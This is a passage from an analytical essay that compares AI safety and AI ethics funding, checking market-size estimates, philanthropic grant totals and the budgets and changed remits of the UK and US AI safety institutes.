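This is still too high, because world IT spending includes household phone bills and the cloud companies' data centers. Counting only software, services and rented cloud infrastructure, which total $3.33 trillion, gives $23 billion to $28 billion. That may leave out too much, since companies also buy laptops and phone lines.

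Even $23 billion is more than eight times the largest 2026 market estimate. Some of the gap could be real, because IBM's figure includes in-house work, which no vendor sells. Executives may also have counted privacy and security work that their companies would have done without AI. The survey can't separate these explanations, so I would not use any of the four results in an estimate of the field. The 7% is more useful for comparing companies that answered the same question.

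### Checks for any market figure

A reader can test most market figures with the free summary and a calculator.

1. **Look at the regional figures.** MarketsandMarkets' regional figures for 2025 are 40%, 30%, 22% and 8% of its world total, to the nearest million dollars. Shares that round suggest that the firm divided up a total instead of adding up sales in each region. Cervicorn gives every region the same share in 2035 as in 2025, which means they all grow at the same rate, yet it calls Asia-Pacific the fastest-growing region.

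2. **Divide the total by a typical price.** MarketsandMarkets puts the price of a large company's governance platform at $100,000 to $500,000 a year. At those prices, Gartner's $492 million would pay for about 1,000 to 4,900 customers. MarketsandMarkets also expects 75% of large enterprises to have governance tools by the end of 2026. If 4,900 customers were 75% of them, the world would have only about 6,500 large enterprises, which is implausibly few. Either most buyers pay much less, or one of the firms is wrong.

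3. **Check a claim that has nothing to do with the forecast.** Cervicorn writes in one place that American states passed 693 AI bills in 2024, and in another that they introduced more than 690. Very few bills become law, so the difference is large. A firm that overlooks it may have overlooked other things.

4. **Compare the forecast with the firm's earlier ones.** Gartner raised its 2026 forecast for spending on AI models from $26.4 billion in January to $32.6 billion in May. If a well-resourced firm can revise the current year by almost a quarter in four months, a forecast for nine years ahead deserves a very wide range.

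5. **Find out what the other side of a comparison measures.** A market figure divided by a philanthropic total compares customers' payments with donors' gifts. The customers' payments also cover the vendor's advertising, sales staff and profit, so a dollar of sales usually buys less than a dollar's worth of work on making AI safe or fair.

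## Counting grants and public budgets

Grants and research budgets offer the closest like-for-like comparison of money, because funders in both AI safety and AI ethics pay for work that few customers would buy. Funders in each field say their own is short of money, but they don't usually compare it with the other. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) compares AI safety with climate philanthropy. The president of the MacArthur Foundation, interviewed for Fast Company's *Big Philanthropy teams up to take on Big AI*, compared public-interest work on AI with the tech industry's investments. In 2025, funders committed about five times as much to existential-risk work as the largest ethics and public-interest coalition pledged per year on average.

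### Grants for existential-risk work

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025 and mainly gives away the money of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building the field, and expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. These figures exclude its biosecurity grants.

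The best overview of the other funders is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, which runs a website where donors fund projects. Manifund tries to count only the AI safety part of each funder's giving, though many entries are guesses from public information. The table adjusts two of the bulletin's 2025 figures to suit a count centered on existential risk.

| Funder | Manifund's figure | Adjusted figure |
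|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $351 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $60 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $29 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $30 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $15 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $10 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |
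| **Total** | **$566 million** | **$502 million** |

The first adjustment replaces Manifund's sum of two public grant lists with Coefficient Giving's own total. One of those lists, worth $85 million, belongs to a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. Manifund also could not find Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant in the public database, a $160 million grant to a new organization, Resolution. A commenter on Jacco's *Historical EA funding data* suspected that the database was missing up to half of the 2025 spending on catastrophic risks.

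The second adjustment removes non-AI grants made by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes Jaan Tallinn's money. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorted the 89 recipients based on their websites. Organizations that clearly worked mainly on AI received $28.2 million, and including those that did some AI work brings the total to $30.6 million. The midpoint is about $29 million.

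The remaining errors are probably small. The Tactical Opportunities Fund gave $1.75 million through Manifund in 2025, so that money appears in two rows. Macroscopic's figure includes work on the welfare of AI systems, which a strict rule would exclude. But the table also omits $7 million from the Future of Life Institute and an unknown sum from the Astralis Foundation.

Coefficient Giving estimated that climate philanthropy totaled $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about 20 times as much as philanthropy for AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI, which is hard to reconcile with its own $168 million. If the other funders in the table gave as much in 2024 as they did in 2025, the AI total would have been about $320 million, and climate would have received 28 to 47 times as much.

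For 2026, Manifund's expected figures total about $1.85 billion, but $650 million of that comes from four funders whose entries are mostly plans or guesses. Longview's $200 million was a target on a hiring page that no longer exists. Macroscopic's "up to $100 million" also covers animal welfare. Astralis had raised a little over $60 million of its $100 million by August.

The fourth is the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Manifund expects it to give $250 million for what the foundation calls AI resilience, which includes biological and cyber defenses and the effects of AI on young people. By November 2026 the foundation had not published a list of these grants. Across all its programs, it had announced $815 million in commitments and approved over $750 million in grant agreements, but had paid out only about $200 million, according to reporting that Manifund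 cites. A total based on announcements would therefore be about four times as large as one based on payments.

### Turning commitments into yearly sums

Coefficient Giving's totals are also commitments, some of which last several years. Its recent grants include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might resist oversight, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Together, these grants total more than $138 million but average about $58 million a year.

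When funding is steady, the difference hardly matters, because payments on old grants make up for the part of new grants that falls in later years. It matters a lot when funding is growing. Suppose that every Coefficient Giving grant paid half its value in the year of the commitment and half in the next:

spending in 2025 = ½ × $168 million + ½ × $351 million ≈ $260 million

spending in 2026 = ½ × $351 million + ½ × $1,000 million ≈ $676 million

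On that assumption, the 2025 total for all the funders in the table falls from $502 million to about $411 million.

Funding per person provides another check. McAleese's 2025 count includes about 900 full-time equivalents outside the UK institute, the European AI Office and the technical teams at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which don't depend on grants. Dividing $502 million by 900 gives over $550,000 per person, and dividing $411 million gives about $450,000. Some of the money pays for computing, courses and students, but figures this high also support the suspicion that the headcount is too low.

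### Grants for ethics and the public interest

The largest pledge on this side comes from Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations that includes Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar Network. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* reports a pledge of $500 million over five years, which averages $100 million a year. Members make some grants on their own and others from a pooled fund. Each member must give in at least one of five areas: democracy, education, the arts, work and security, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025).

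The published awards are much smaller than the pledge. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, from May 2026, describes the first grants from the pool. Only $8 million of that sum went to named organizations, and the other $10 million was for an open call, which Humanity AI (2026) launched in September. MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People* lists another $10 million that MacArthur gave separately in support of the coalition. The named awards in the two announcements therefore also total $18 million. The other foundations have probably made their own grants, but the coalition doesn't seem to publish a running total.

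Much of this money supports work outside AI ethics. The method used for the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives a rough range. A strict reader might count five of the pooled grants, including $500,000 each for the AI Now Institute and DAIR, and $1 million from MacArthur for journalists who investigate the effects of AI, for a total of $3.5 million. The rest includes $2 million for a forum on AI and social science and $1 million for work on AI and geopolitics. AI ethics thus receives between 19% and 100% of the $18 million, and between $19 million and $100 million a year if the whole pledge has the same mix.

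Humanity AI's $10 million *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) will add little to a count of research budgets because it excludes projects that are mainly research. The funder excludes them because it wants teachers, workers and artists to take the lead. The grants can last up to three years, so the total could be as little as $3.3 million a year.

Some other large sums have "AI" and "communities" in their descriptions but belong in neither field, because they fund building or using AI tools rather than research on safety or ethics. The Gates Foundation, Ballmer Group and other funders pledged $1 billion over 15 years, or about $67 million a year, to build AI tools for people such as public defenders and social workers. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 local non-profits exploring how they might use AI.

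An analyst also can't sort grants by funder, because some funders support both safety and responsible-AI work. The Packard Foundation belongs to Humanity AI, but its *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records $450,000 for meetings of scientists about reducing risks from AI. Packard also helped pay for a $10 million safety research fund with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Tallinn, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Conversely, Longterm Wiki's *Grant to AI Futures Project* lists $170,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund for a responsible-AI laboratory at Cornell. Program names can mislead too. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has a "Fairness Track", but the name alone doesn't make its grants AI ethics, and the track supplied only $8 million of the $63 million recommended in the main 2026 round.

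The biggest gap is that nobody appears to have published a list like Manifund's for AI ethics. Humanity AI's $100 million a year is therefore a minimum for pledges, and universities and research councils also fund ethics research. Other funders would still have to add about $400 million a year for ethics to match the 2025 safety total. Ethics would need about $4.5 billion a year for safety and ethics together to be ten times as large as safety alone.

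### Public institutes that changed their remit

Government budgets are harder to classify because a minister can change what an institute works on without changing how much it spends. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) planned to give the AI Security Institute £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years. The £240 million "total" in its table leaves out the first year, so dividing it by five would understate the annual budget. The institute has since moved to the Cabinet Office, so anyone who checks only DSIT's budget might wrongly conclude that the funding had ended.

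The UK's AI Security Institute was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced the new name and said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would study serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and a new team would work on criminal uses of AI such as fraud and images of child sexual abuse. The announcement also quoted Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, promising that the institute's work "won't change".

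Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that the institute's new name reflected priorities the team had always had. But in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, experts worried that the government was turning from safety to national security. Both accounts can be true if the institute had done little work on bias. An analyst would need to know how much the institute had previously spent on bias before using the change as evidence that safety takes money from ethics. If that spending had been 10% of a £66 million budget, for example, £6.6 million would have moved from ethics to other work.

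In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) said his department still dealt with bias through its work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge. DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025) puts the challenge's total funding at just over £465,000, less than 1% of what the institute receives in one year. The challenge is only part of Britain's public spending on fairness.

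According to the letter, the institute would also remain concerned with harm that AI models themselves might cause without a malicious user. A narrow count should therefore include the institute's work on loss of control and weapons, but not its work on fraud or abuse images. A broad count based on preventing harm should include all of this work, both before and after the institute's name changed.

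The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has £27 million for research on keeping AI under human control, and the institute has announced the first 60 awards. The project's backers include Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, so adding the full £27 million to both the institute's budget and the backers' totals would count some of the money twice.

A few months later, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the U.S. AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center's evaluations would focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). It would also look into foreign influence through rival countries' AI systems.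 Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, CIO Dive reported.

Observers disagreed about how much the renaming of the US AI Safety Institute changed its work. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a move away from long-term risk and public accountability toward speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the core mission continuing under a new name. For a budget count, the two readings differ mainly over work on loss of control, a risk that is hard to demonstrate before it happens. Tests of whether AI can help with biological weapons belong in a narrow count under either reading.

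The center is still part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and NIST (2025) expected it to work regularly with the agency's other AI programs. An analyst should look for the center's own budget line, because NIST's total for AI would include standards work that has little to do with catastrophic risk.

| Budget | Count centered on existential risk | Broad, harm-based count |
|---|---|---|
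| UK AI Security Institute | Weapons, the most serious cyber risks and loss of control | All |
| UK Fairness Innovation Challenge | None | All |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Biological and chemical weapons and the most serious cyber risks | All testing for harm |

*A genealogy of AI safety* found that government funding for the field overtook philanthropic funding around 2023, though philanthropic funding may well be larger again now. At $1.30 to the pound, the UK institute's £66 million is about $86 million, or a quarter of Coefficient Giving's commitments for 2025. Adding that whole sum to the safety total and the fairness challenge to the ethics total barely changes how the two totals compare.

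### Why sales give a different ratio

The next table gives the ratio of safety money plus the added money to safety money alone. It shows how that ratio changes when the added money is market revenue.

| What is added | Safety grants | Added money | Both ÷ safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity AI's yearly pledge | $502 million (2025) | $100 million | 1.2 |
| The same, with Coefficient Giving's grants spread over two years | $411 million (2025) | $100 million | 1.2 |
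| MarketsandMarkets' estimate of responsible-AI sales | $502 million (2025) | $1.92 billion (2025) | 4.8 |
| The range of estimates for 2026 sales | $1.85 billion (2026) | $1.3 billion to $2.72 billion (2026) | 1.7 to 2.5 |
| Cervicorn's sales forecast for 2035 | $502 million (2025) | $68.93 billion (2035) | 138 |

Only the last row supports a claim that the broad field is orders of magnitude larger, and it compares sales a decade from now with grants from 2025. When both figures are from the same year, the ratio is less than five. The ratio is even lower in 2026 because safety grants have grown quickly.

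Even a same-year comparison treats a vendor's sales as if they were a research budget. A vendor might spend only a fifth of its sales on research and development, and half of that on a better dashboard. A university also loses part of a grant to overheads, but the funder pays for the research itself, and the results are usually public. To put vendors in a research count, an analyst would need:

research money = sales × share spent on research and development × share of that research that fits the boundary rule

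With the made-up shares above, $192 million of the $1.92 billion in sales is relevant research. Adding that to the $100 million from Humanity AI would make the combined field 1.6 times the size of safety alone, not 4.8 times.

Investments in AI safety also need to be counted carefully. *A genealogy of AI safety* counted about $268 million of venture capital in safety startups, money that it says "expects a return, not a grant". Coefficient Giving has made this distinction less clear by investing in AI and biosecurity companies and, by default, donating its shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. An analyst could reasonably count such an investment as safety funding when the company receives it, but should not count the donated shares as a second grant to AI safety.
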